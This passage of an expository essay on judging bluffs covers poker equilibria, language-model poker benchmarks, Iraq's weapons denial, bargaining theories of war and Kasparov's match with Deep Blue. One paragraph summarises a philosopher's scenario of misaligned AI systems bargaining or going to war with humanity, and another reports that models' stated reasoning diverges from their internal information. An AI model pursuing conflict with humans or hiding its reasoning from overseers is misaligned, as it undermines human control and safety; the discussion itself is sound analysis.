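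In twelve such hands, the rival shows four jacks on average and an equilibrium player shows three. The listener needs about 170 such hands to get from even odds to 20 to 1. That takes nearly 700 deals, because the listener holds the queen and faces a bet in only a quarter of deals against this rival. The calls cost nothing on average if the rival is an equilibrium player.

The search would be much shorter if the listener could see every card. The listener could compare the rival's rate of betting the jack with one third, the rate for an equilibrium player who bets every king. About 50 jacks would be enough to reach 20 to 1, and the rival gets that many in about 150 deals.

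*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes of expected value, which lose chips even to a perfect opponent who doesn't adapt, from mistakes of frequency, which lose chips only to an opponent who notices and adjusts. Betting too many jacks is a mistake of frequency. A listener who keeps to the equilibrium strategy never punishes it, because each bluff still breaks even against that strategy. Opening with a bet on the queen is a mistake of expected value. A listener holding the jack folds, one holding the king calls, and the bettor ends up on average a sixth of a chip worse off than by checking.

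Adjusting is also risky. If the listener starts calling with every queen, the rival can stop bluffing and bet only kings, and the listener then loses a chip on each call.

### People who lie too rarely

In one experiment people made the opposite mistake. Holm (2004, *Biases in Bluffing*) had 42 economics students at Lund University in Sweden play a bluffing game face to face. One player looked at a card and said whether it was red or black, and the other guessed whether the statement was true. The guesser won 15 kronor (about $2) if the guess was correct, and otherwise the speaker won the same amount. In equilibrium the speaker lies half the time.

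The speakers told the truth in 137 of 210 statements, or 65 per cent, so always answering "true" would have won that share of the rounds. The guessers answered "true" only 46 per cent of the time and won 48 per cent of the rounds. They trusted too little, unlike the overly trusting receivers in the experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer.

Holm had expected that some people might be better at recognising truths than lies. He cites a review of about 40 studies in which people correctly identified 67 per cent of truths and 44 per cent of lies. In his model, the guesser sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that a statement is true. When the sign is missing, a lie becomes more likely, so the guesser leans towards "false". This gives the speaker a reason to be honest, so the speaker tells the truth more than half the time. The same reasoning leads to the odd prediction that speakers should lie more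 often to guessers who are good at spotting lies.

The results fit only part of the model. In its equilibrium, guessers win as often as speakers tell the truth, so with speakers honest 65 per cent of the time, guessers should have won 65 per cent of the time. Holm concluded that neither the standard theory nor his own had strong and consistent support. Speakers may have been honest simply because they disliked lying, and Holm found that more altruistic players did worse at bluffing. If dislike of lying is the explanation, people may bluff more freely at poker, where a bet is not a statement.

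### Libratus and Pluribus

In a full game of poker, an odd bet may come from a rival who plays badly or from one who understands the game better than the player facing it. Four professionals met this problem in 2017 when they played Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Brown's account of the match. With $100 in the pot, a human professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might sit for five minutes, wondering whether Libratus had the best hand or was bluffing.

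By the formula for larger bets, Libratus could bluff on nearly half of its bets of a hundred times the pot and still leave calling no better than folding. The decision was hard because a professional who called risked that amount with a nearly even chance of losing it.

Good players had neglected overbets, which are bets much larger than the pot, because they associated them with bad players who put in all their chips for no reason. Given those players' record, honest error was a reasonable explanation for an overbet, but the right explanation for Libratus's overbets was superior ability. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Science* that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the size of the stakes, and Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual winnings at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

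At the end of each day, the professionals received a record of the cards Libratus had held in every hand, whereas a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. Such a record makes a faulty bluffing rate much easier to find, as in the three-card game. They still lost, which suggests that the program's bluffing rates left them little to exploit. According to Brown, they said afterward that they would overbet more themselves, and overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

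In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. Playing against five of them at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Pluribus overbet too, and it often made the "donk bet", in which a player who ended one betting round with a call opens the next with a bet. Players had named this move after the donkey, their word for a poor player.

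A listener can rarely recognise a better player from a few hands, because luck decides many of them. Provost and colleagues note that matches between people and programs have to run for weeks to give a clear result. Their benchmark uses a statistical correction for luck that needs only a tenth as many hands.

### Language models at bluffing games

Libratus calculated its strategy for poker alone. Researchers have since tested language models, which learn mostly from general text, and found that many bluff at the wrong rate. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models play Kuhn poker against copies of themselves in eight languages. The table gives their average betting rates and what those rates imply for a listener who has the queen.

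| Model | Bets the jack | Bets the queen | Bets the king | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Average gain from calling, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1.7% | 55.1% | 95.5% | 2% | −0.93 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.5% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Ministral 3 | 44.4% | 56.7% | 71.8% | 38% | 0.53 |

A listener holding the queen should always fold to Gemma and always call Ministral. Qwen bet the jack 22.5 per cent of the time in Spanish and 47.4 per cent in Arabic, but bet the king about equally often in both languages, so the listener should fold to Qwen in Spanish and call in Arabic. All three models bet the queen more than half the time, although an equilibrium player never does.

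Ministral also folded the king 16 per cent of the time when facing a bet, even though the king can't lose. It may not have been tracking which cards are strong, so its many bets with the jack are weak evidence of deliberate bluffing. Gemma almost never folded the king, so it seemed to distinguish strong cards from weak ones, but it hardly ever bluffed.

Larger models also lost at no-limit hold'em. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues reported on 14 language models that each played 5,000 hands against a program close to equilibrium. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 per 100 but was still easy to read in some situations. For example, when the opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold.

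The models seemed to choose the best action for the hand they held, without considering how they would play the other hands they might have had. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) gives a reason this fails. Most written poker advice is about particular hands, but a bluffing rate applies to the whole set of hands a player might hold. A model can give a plausible reason for each bet and still bluff too often or too rarely overall.

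OpenAI's models had a similar weakness at Liar's Poker, in which players make rising bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that the models bid by a fixed calculation of probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Their bids revealed the digits they held. A program trained for the game won 55 per cent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3.

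In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), every language model lost at two simpler forms of poker to a program that played an equilibrium strategy, but some of the larger models matched or beat weaker programs that didn't.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote detailed expert advice for different situations and had a program give the model only the parts that applied to the current hand. This cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7 against the opponent that Provost and colleagues had used.

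Some of the models' odd bets may come from honest errors about their own cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, mostly by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 said it had a king and a queen and "complete air", meaning nothing of value, when it had three fours. If it had bet on that belief, it would have meant to bluff but accidentally represented its hand truthfully, much as Ibbieta did with his answer about the cemetery.

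Researchers who want to count bluffs therefore need to know what the player intended as well as what cards it held. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands together and recorded the reasoning each gave for its actions. Another language model read the reasoning and judged whether each bet on a weak hand was a deliberate bluff. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, which also reflected whether the bluffs worked, but Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips.

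That method depends on the written reasoning matching whatever produced the bet. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that what models state differs from the information they hold internally. In a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity predicted an opponent's hidden card more accurately than the model did when asked. The models also used this information poorly. Across the games in the study, choosing the best action for the internal estimates would have improved the result about 95 per cent of the time.

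## Iraq's denial that it had banned weapons, 2002–2003

In the winter of 2002–2003, governments that doubted Iraq's denial that it had banned weapons could check it only through slow inspections or by invading the country. The United States and Britain judged the denial false and invaded. Their search teams then found that it had been largely true.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay until it complied. UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998, and Iraq then refused to readmit them for nearly four years. In September 2002, under pressure from the United States and others, it agreed to let them return. In November the Security Council demanded access to every site and a full declaration of Iraq's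 weapons programmes.

### What Iraq declared and what inspectors could check

On 7 December 2002 Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Iraq maintained that it had no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left in 1998 and had not made or bought any since. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) that they could neither confirm nor disprove this. In a few cases they had information that seemed to contradict Iraq's account, but most questions remained open simply because Iraq had supplied no evidence to support its answers.

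Blix gave examples the next month in *An Update on Inspection* (2003). Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but the number in an Iraqi air force document was 13,000. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but offered no convincing evidence that it had done so. It also resubmitted an old document without the table listing 650 kilograms of imported material for growing bacteria. The omission looked deliberate because somebody had renumbered the pages.

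Missing records are weak evidence of hidden weapons, because a government that had poured away its anthrax in secret would have no more proof of destroying it than one that had kept it. The renumbered pages are stronger evidence that Iraq was hiding something, but it could have been hiding the size of its old programme rather than remaining weapons.

The inspectors were better at checking places. Iraq let them into every site they asked to see, including presidential sites and private homes, nearly always promptly. They found a few empty chemical warheads in a bunker, which Iraq said it had overlooked since 1991. One type of missile had flown 183 kilometres in Iraq's own tests, and in March Iraq began destroying those missiles under UN supervision. Foreign intelligence agencies had reported mobile and underground weapons factories. Blix said in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly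 report of UNMOVIC* (7 March 2003) that inspectors had looked for both and so far found neither.

Quantities were much harder to check. Iraq offered to measure the anthrax it had dumped at one site, but even a perfect measurement would not show how much Iraq had made. Witnesses might have helped, but only 10 of the 38 people the inspectors asked for private interviews accepted on the inspectors' terms. Blix estimated that the main questions would take months to resolve. The UN withdrew its staff eleven days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

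### What American and British intelligence inferred

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Iraq had biological weapons, mobile factories for making them, and probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key points, and believed they were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid them so well.

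In a chapter titled *Case Study* (2005), a US presidential commission examined how the agencies had reached these conclusions. It thought their starting assumption that Iraq had banned weapons was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past and, before 1991, had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service suspected. But analysts came to hold the assumption so firmly that they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons, and treated contrary evidence as a sign of further deception.

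Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes is the clearest example. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts called a cover story. Iraq's explanation was weak evidence, since it would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The tubes themselves were stronger evidence, because they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match would be expected if Iraq was making rockets, but an odd coincidence if it was making centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau argued in a dissent printed in the estimate that the tubes were most likely for rockets, and noted that Iraq had made little effort to keep the purchases secret.

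Analysts also misread satellite pictures that seemed to show growing activity at ammunition depots. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts didn't know how much it had grown. With more pictures, they would have seen more lorries whether or not Iraq was making weapons.

Nearly all the information about mobile biological factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Several other sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but intelligence officers dismissed these reports as disinformation. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

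Britain's official inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, found similar faults. According to its *Executive Summary*, British judgements relied too heavily on Iraq's past behaviour as a guide to its current actions. MPR News reported in *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) that Chilcot also criticised the heads of the intelligence services for failing to consider that Iraq might no longer have the weapons.

### The value of a clean inspection

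A fruitless search should reassure a listener more if it was more likely to find any weapons that existed. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener is 90 per cent sure a rival has hidden weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the weapons exist, each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of finding them and a 70 per cent chance of finding nothing. If they don't exist, every inspection finds nothing. Each fruitless inspection therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7. After eight, the odds are 9 × 0.7⁸, or about 0.52 to 1, a probability of 34 per cent.

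If the listener thinks the rival hides things so well that each visit has only a 2 per cent chance of success, the same eight visits multiply the odds by 0.98⁸, or 0.85, and the listener is still 88 per cent sure.

| Clean visits | Belief if each visit has a 30% chance of success | Belief if each visit has a 2% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 68% | 89% |
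| 8 | 34% | 88% |
| 16 | 3% | 87% |

Two people could watch the same inspections, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach very different conclusions about whether Iraq had banned weapons, because they disagree about how well it could hide them. The more suspicious person would need about 141 inspections with no weapons found to lower the probability they assign to Iraq having them to 34 per cent.

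The inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites before they left Iraq. Suppose Iraq had banned weapons and each visit had even a 2 per cent chance of finding them, independently of the others. Then 731 visits that found nothing would cut a 90 per cent belief that Iraq had such weapons to less than one in 100,000. But the chances may not have been independent. If spies warned Iraq of every visit, for example, all the visits would fail for the same reason.

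Suppose the listener begins with a 45 per cent belief in weapons that an inspection could find, a 45 per cent belief in weapons that no inspection could find, and a 10 per cent belief that there are none. A very long run of inspections that find nothing rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two in the same proportion as before. The listener's total belief in weapons falls only from 90 per cent to 82, all of it now belief in weapons that no inspection could find. The arithmetic is correct, but with these starting beliefs, inspections can hardly change the listener's mind about whether weapons exist.

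Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years, which gave some reason for such pessimism. But in 1991 inspectors often announced their destinations 24 hours ahead, giving Iraq time to move things. In 2003 they arrived without notice and could follow up tips from foreign intelligence agencies, so a visit that found nothing should have been stronger evidence that Iraq was telling the truth.

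Letting the inspectors in was also evidence that Iraq's denial was true. It resembles a costly signal, because inspections are riskier for a government with something to hide. Charles Duelfer, who led the later search for weapons, called it a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). But the signal was weaker because Iraq expected an attack if it refused. A government with hidden weapons might also have let the inspectors in and hoped they wouldn't find them.

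### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Duelfer's team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country after the invasion and questioned captured officials. Its 2004 findings include a long account of Saddam Hussein's aims, *Regime Strategic Intent*. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. Saddam had ended the nuclear programme the same year. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned that programme in about 1995.

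The denial was still not wholly true. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's intelligence service had run secret laboratories for testing poisons, partly on human subjects, and had never declared them to the UN. Iraq had designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. Its officials also kept giving the UN information they knew was false about what had happened to its stocks of biological agents. Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although the group found no written plan to do so.

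However, Saddam seems to have believed Iraq's main claim. One of his ministers recalled him asking colleagues in the autumn of 2002, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" The American and British governments had chosen the wrong explanation. They were partly at fault, since the agencies could have found their mistakes about the tubes and the satellite pictures by rechecking material they already had. But Iraq also knew things that outsiders had almost no way of finding out. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy weapons. This advantage fits the definition of superior ability, although it came from inside knowledge rather than skill.

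### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq had earned its reputation for deception over years. In 1991 it declared some of its weapons, hid others, and then secretly destroyed most of the hidden ones without keeping proper records. One of Saddam's advisers later judged that decision about as harmful to Iraq as the invasion of Kuwait.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials feared that he would reveal documents the government had hidden, so they moved boxes of them to his chicken farm and invited UN inspectors to look, as if he had hidden them himself. The inspectors noticed pebbles among the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look undisturbed. The documents were genuine and useful, but the trick destroyed trust in later Iraqi declarations. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq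 learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions.

Much of the later secrecy had nothing to do with banned weapons. Iraq moved military equipment to protect it from air strikes, and hid evidence of illegal purchases of conventional arms. In 1998 Saddam barred inspectors from a party headquarters, reportedly because he feared they would give away his location to American bombers, but to outsiders this looked much like hiding weapons.

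Saddam may also have wanted Iran to stay unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons. He believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he kept up the appearance of having such weapons to deter Iran, while trying to satisfy the UN enough to end sanctions. These aims conflicted, because any proof that convinced the inspectors would also have shown Iran that Iraq didn't have the weapons.

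The evidence for this motive comes mainly from prisoners who feared prosecution. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of these prisoners, said that Saddam did not want to look weak and did not reveal that he was deceiving the world about the weapons. But al-Majid also said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and al-Majid denied any part in the chemical attacks on the Kurds. Stronger evidence comes from before the war, when a source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit it had no such weapons, because in the Middle East that would amount to suicide.

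Fear of Iran explains Iraq's vagueness in the 1990s better than its conduct in the last months before the invasion. In December 2002 Saddam ordered his commanders to cooperate completely with the inspectors, but by then Iraq could not easily prove what it had done in 1991.

Saddam's own generals were also confused. He had hinted for years that he was holding something in reserve, and many of them honestly but wrongly believed Iraq had a secret arsenal. They were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, had not known of any such weapons, but he began to wonder when he heard how certain President Bush was. He was treating another person's confidence as evidence, much as the reasoners in Aumann's theorem do. He could not know that Bush's confidence rested partly on invented reports and partly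 on Iraq's own past lies.

### Why states that would both lose by fighting still fight

The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war is costly and both sides should prefer some settlement. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 from a war and the second expects 30. Any split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if the first state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, they expect 70 and 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much.

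Two rival states could settle their disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that this fails because each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state that seems stronger gets better terms, so a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one, and its rival couldn't tell from the claims which it was facing. A state may also hide a real advantage because the enemy could prepare for it.

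Fearon's second main explanation for war is that a state may not trust its rival to keep a bargain later. This also applied to Iraq, because proving that it had no banned weapons in 2003 would not have shown that it would go without them once sanctions ended. Saddam did intend to rebuild his weapons programs.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational states cannot go to war merely because both expect to do well. As in Aumann's theorem, each side learns from what the other is willing to do. Suppose each state's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each state knows only its own army's strength. Evenly matched armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. Either state can prevent a war by insisting on an equal split of the 100 at stake.

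A state with a strong army gives itself a 65 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 55 from a war after costs and is tempted to fight. A state with a weak army expects only 25 and would insist on the split, which is worth 50, so war can happen only when both armies are strong. A state that works this out realises that it has a 50 per cent chance of winning any war that actually happens and would gain only 40, so it should accept the split.

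In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected that Fey and Ramsay let either state secure peace on fixed terms, whereas in standard crisis models one state makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight.

Suppose both states know that the first has a strong army, and the first thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the second's army is weak. The first could safely demand 60 out of 100, since even a strong opponent expects only 40 from a war. If it demanded 90, a weak opponent would accept, since it expects only 10 from a war, but a strong one would fight, and the first state would then expect 40. The larger demand still has a higher average return, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, so a rational state takes the risk. If the opponent is in fact strong, the first state gives itself a 74 per cent chance of winning before the war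 and the second gives itself 50 per cent, so both are too optimistic for any split to satisfy them.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who can stop a war. Iraq's position in March 2003 was closer to the one Slantchev and Tarar describe. President Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and Saddam could not choose peace on any other terms. Neither model explains Saddam's optimism, though. He thought his army could hold out for at least a month without banned weapons, and he did not consult the advisers who knew better.

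### Feigned weakness

Strong states sometimes pretend to be weak. Slantchev's main example in *Feigning Weakness* is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea, and threatened to intervene. American officials looked for the preparations that a serious threat would require, such as a large movement of troops or air-raid precautions in Beijing, and saw almost none, so they concluded China was bluffing. But more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the mountains in secret, under orders to freeze if an aircraft passed overhead. By late November the Americans believed they faced at most 70,000, and the Chinese counter-attack shattered their offensive.

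Open preparations might have deterred the Americans, but they would also have exposed the troops to bombing and given the Americans time to reinforce. In Slantchev's model of this dilemma, a rival that knows its own strength makes a demand, and the listener accepts or rejects it. If the listener rejects it, it can pay to mobilise extra forces before the war begins, but they are worth the expense only against a strong rival.

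Suppose mobilising costs the listener 20 on a prize of 100. It cuts a strong rival's chance of winning from 80 per cent to 50, and a weak rival's from 40 per cent to 30. Before the cost, the listener gains 30 by mobilising against a strong rival and 10 against a weak one, so it should mobilise only if it thinks the rival is more likely strong than weak. A strong rival gets better terms if the listener recognises its strength, but is much more likely to win a war if the listener doesn't.

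In Slantchev's equilibrium, a weak rival always makes a small demand, while a strong one sometimes makes a large demand and sometimes copies the small one. The listener is more likely to reject the large demand, and mobilises only after rejecting it. If a strong rival feigns weakness half the time, a listener who began at even odds should still see a one in three chance that a rival making a small demand is strong.

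The same reasoning limits what anyone could infer from Iraq's failure to display any banned weapons. If Iraq had had them, it might still have denied it, both to avoid provoking an attack and to surprise the invaders. Iraq's conduct during the invasion provided better evidence. The Iraq Survey Group saw no sign that Iraq used any banned weapons, and several senior Iraqi officers told the group that Saddam would have used them to save his government if he had had them.

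The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically and that are roughly as powerful as humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Bargains would also be hard to keep if AI systems were quickly growing stronger. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and designing AI systems to analyse information more as people do. He accepts that his argument would not apply to AI systems so much stronger than humanity that they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

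## Kasparov's reading of Deep Blue's moves, 1997

Goldstein's point that AI capabilities are hard to measure already applied to a chess computer in 1997. That May, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against IBM's Deep Blue and had to judge it almost entirely by its moves. He and others attributed those moves to error, superior ability and cheating, and his own worst decision in the match was a mistake he could have caught.

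Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and most experts expected him to win again. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), IBM's new machine used hundreds of purpose-built chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had worked full time on its chess knowledge. Deep Blue won the 1997 match 3½–2½.

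A chess player who makes a move implies that they know of nothing better. Deep Blue scored each position in hundredths of a pawn and was supposed to play the move that scored highest. The score was the nearest thing it had to a belief, so its honest errors were moves that it scored too highly. Any bluff would have come from IBM, which presented the moves as the machine's own. That would have been false if a grandmaster had chosen some of them. Kasparov could not verify this, because the computer was out of his sight and a member of IBM's team moved its pieces.

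### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, he had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. On its 44th move, Deep Blue moved a rook to Kasparov's end of the board, which did nothing to slow the pawns. Kasparov advanced one of them, and IBM's team resigned.

Deep Blue could have lasted longer by giving check with the rook. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn that follow this defence to move 60. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, told Foo (2014) in the radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to another. He attributed this to a bug that made it play at random. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer, gives a similar account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. According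 to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), he wrote that the bug kept the computer from playing the move it had calculated to be best, and that the team fixed it only after game 4.

The rook move didn't match the program's own scores, so it was more like a slip of the tongue than an honest error.

The statistician Nate Silver believed the move played a large part in Kasparov's defeat. In a passage quoted by Boyd (2015), he argued that Kasparov decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". Kasparov might have reasoned that a machine that passes up a long defence may have calculated that the defence loses too, which would mean it can calculate further ahead than any human. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night searching for the logic behind the move. He guessed that Kasparov went into game 2 overestimating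 the machine, but said he didn't know whether this was true.

Kasparov disputes this. Through his aide Mig Greengard, he told Foo that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his play. A denial by the loser 17 years later is not strong evidence, but accounts from 1997 support it. Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant after the first game and thought the machine had played just as he expected. In *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, Weber (1997) reported that Kasparov said after the last game that he had been sure the computer would make certain kinds of mistakes, "and I was correct in Game ...". He probably would not have said this if he had thought the rook move was genius. His team may well have spent an evening studying the move, but they could have been trying to find out whether it was a mistake.

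Some press accounts confuse this move with a much better one from game 2. TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* suggests that the glitch produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places the famous 44th move in the second game. Finley, in *Wired* in 2012, didn't specify which game it came from, and applied to it a grandmaster's praise for "an incredibly refined move" that was about game 2. The machine also played a weak 44th move in game 2, with its king, which probably added to the confusion. The move Kasparov suspected came from an unusually long calculation, but readers of these accounts would conclude that he mistook a random move for a human one.

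### The pawns that Deep Blue declined in game 2

In the second game, Kasparov chose a cramped, blocked position because computers had a reputation for playing such positions badly. By move 36, Deep Blue could move its queen to b6 and win two pawns. Chess programs of the time rarely turned down material, and Kasparov liked to set traps that relied on this.

According to Nunn's notes, the trap was that Kasparov would push his central pawn from e5 to e4 while White's queen was collecting pawns. This would free the bishop stuck behind that pawn and open a square for his queen, giving him counterplay in return for the two pawns he lost. Nunn wrote that most programs, including the commercial ones Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns.

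Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead. On move 37 it put its bishop on e4 (written Be4), directly in front of the pawn that Kasparov needed to push. The move left Kasparov with nothing active to do, and Nunn called it cruel.

Kasparov later wrote in *Time* that Deep Blue had refused a short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". After the third game, he suggested that human players might have been choosing its moves. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he repeatedly said that he "knew" how computers played and that only the best players in the world could have found Be4.

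Schaeffer and Plaat, who had both worked on game-playing programs, saw nothing suspicious. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move. It first favored moving its queen to b6, but the score for that move fell as the search went deep enough to reach Kasparov's counterplay. After about 15 minutes in total, it chose Be4, which kept its gains without the drawbacks. At 200 million positions a second, it could examine about 180 billion positions in 15 minutes, compared with 36 billion in the usual three.

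The team's technical paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), calls this extra allowance "panic time". The program could exceed its normal limit when the score of its preferred move dropped, and the resulting longer search looked to Kasparov like a sense of danger.

In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no visible reason, and Kasparov said he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". TIME recounts that he later discovered the program had calculated far enough to find that the sacrifice would work. He used this knowledge to win the match. By 1997, he had therefore already seen deep calculation produce a move that looked human.

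### What other programs make of the move

In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) gave the position to the strongest programs available. They all agreed with Deep Blue's exchange of pawns at move 36, but also found little wrong with moving the queen to b6 first, provided that White followed with Be4 instead of taking pawns. Deep Blue had more than one way to win, so a grandmaster would not have needed to save it from a blunder at that point.

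By move 37 the choice mattered more. In *Deep Blue*, a computer chess forum thread with analysis by Corbit, one contributor reported that a recent program, Stockfish 14.1, put White ahead by 2.28 pawns after Be4 but by only 0.64 after the queen move. A weaker program may rate the two moves almost equally. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Bob Hyatt found that the preferred move kept changing as the search went on, so the time limit largely determined which one the program chose.

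One of Albert Silver's readers objected that a program from 2015 can't show what a machine could do in 1997. A program that already existed then is a better test. Another contributor to the forum thread ran Rebel 8.0, released for home computers in 1996, on software that imitates an old PC. It chose Be4 after an hour, but Fritz 5.32, from about the same period, never found the move. The contributor didn't know how long the search would have taken on a real PC from 1996, but Deep Blue was far faster than any of those PCs.

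Kasparov's suspicion depended on how likely he thought an unaided machine was to play Be4. He had practised against commercial programs, including Fritz, which was known for grabbing pawns. He knew those programs well, but they were a poor guide to Deep Blue, which had special hardware and a year of tuning by a grandmaster.

### A resignation in a drawn position

Eight moves after Be4, Deep Blue moved a rook to a6, attacking Kasparov's queen. Exchanging queens would have led to a slow loss, and he resigned.

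He had missed another move. He could have moved his queen to e3 and let White capture his bishop. White would then have been well ahead in material, but Kasparov's queen could have checked the white king over and over without letting it escape. This is called perpetual check, and it makes the game a draw. The Independent's *Chess*, a newspaper column written during the match, reports that one computer's analysis suggested White could avoid the checks by advancing a pawn on the king's side, but further analysis found a pawn move for Black that saved the draw.

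Players on the internet worked out within hours that Kasparov had resigned a drawn position. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, his team put off telling him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and then conceded that he had missed a draw. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

One participant in the forum thread recalled that several people had spent all night running every computer they had to establish the draw, but another, Uri Blass, thought that White kept some advantage and that the programs reporting a draw were wrong. Either way, Kasparov's position was much less bad than he believed. Komodo 8, one of the programs that Albert Silver used, put White about two pawns ahead a move earlier, but only 0.4 ahead once Black's queen reached e3.

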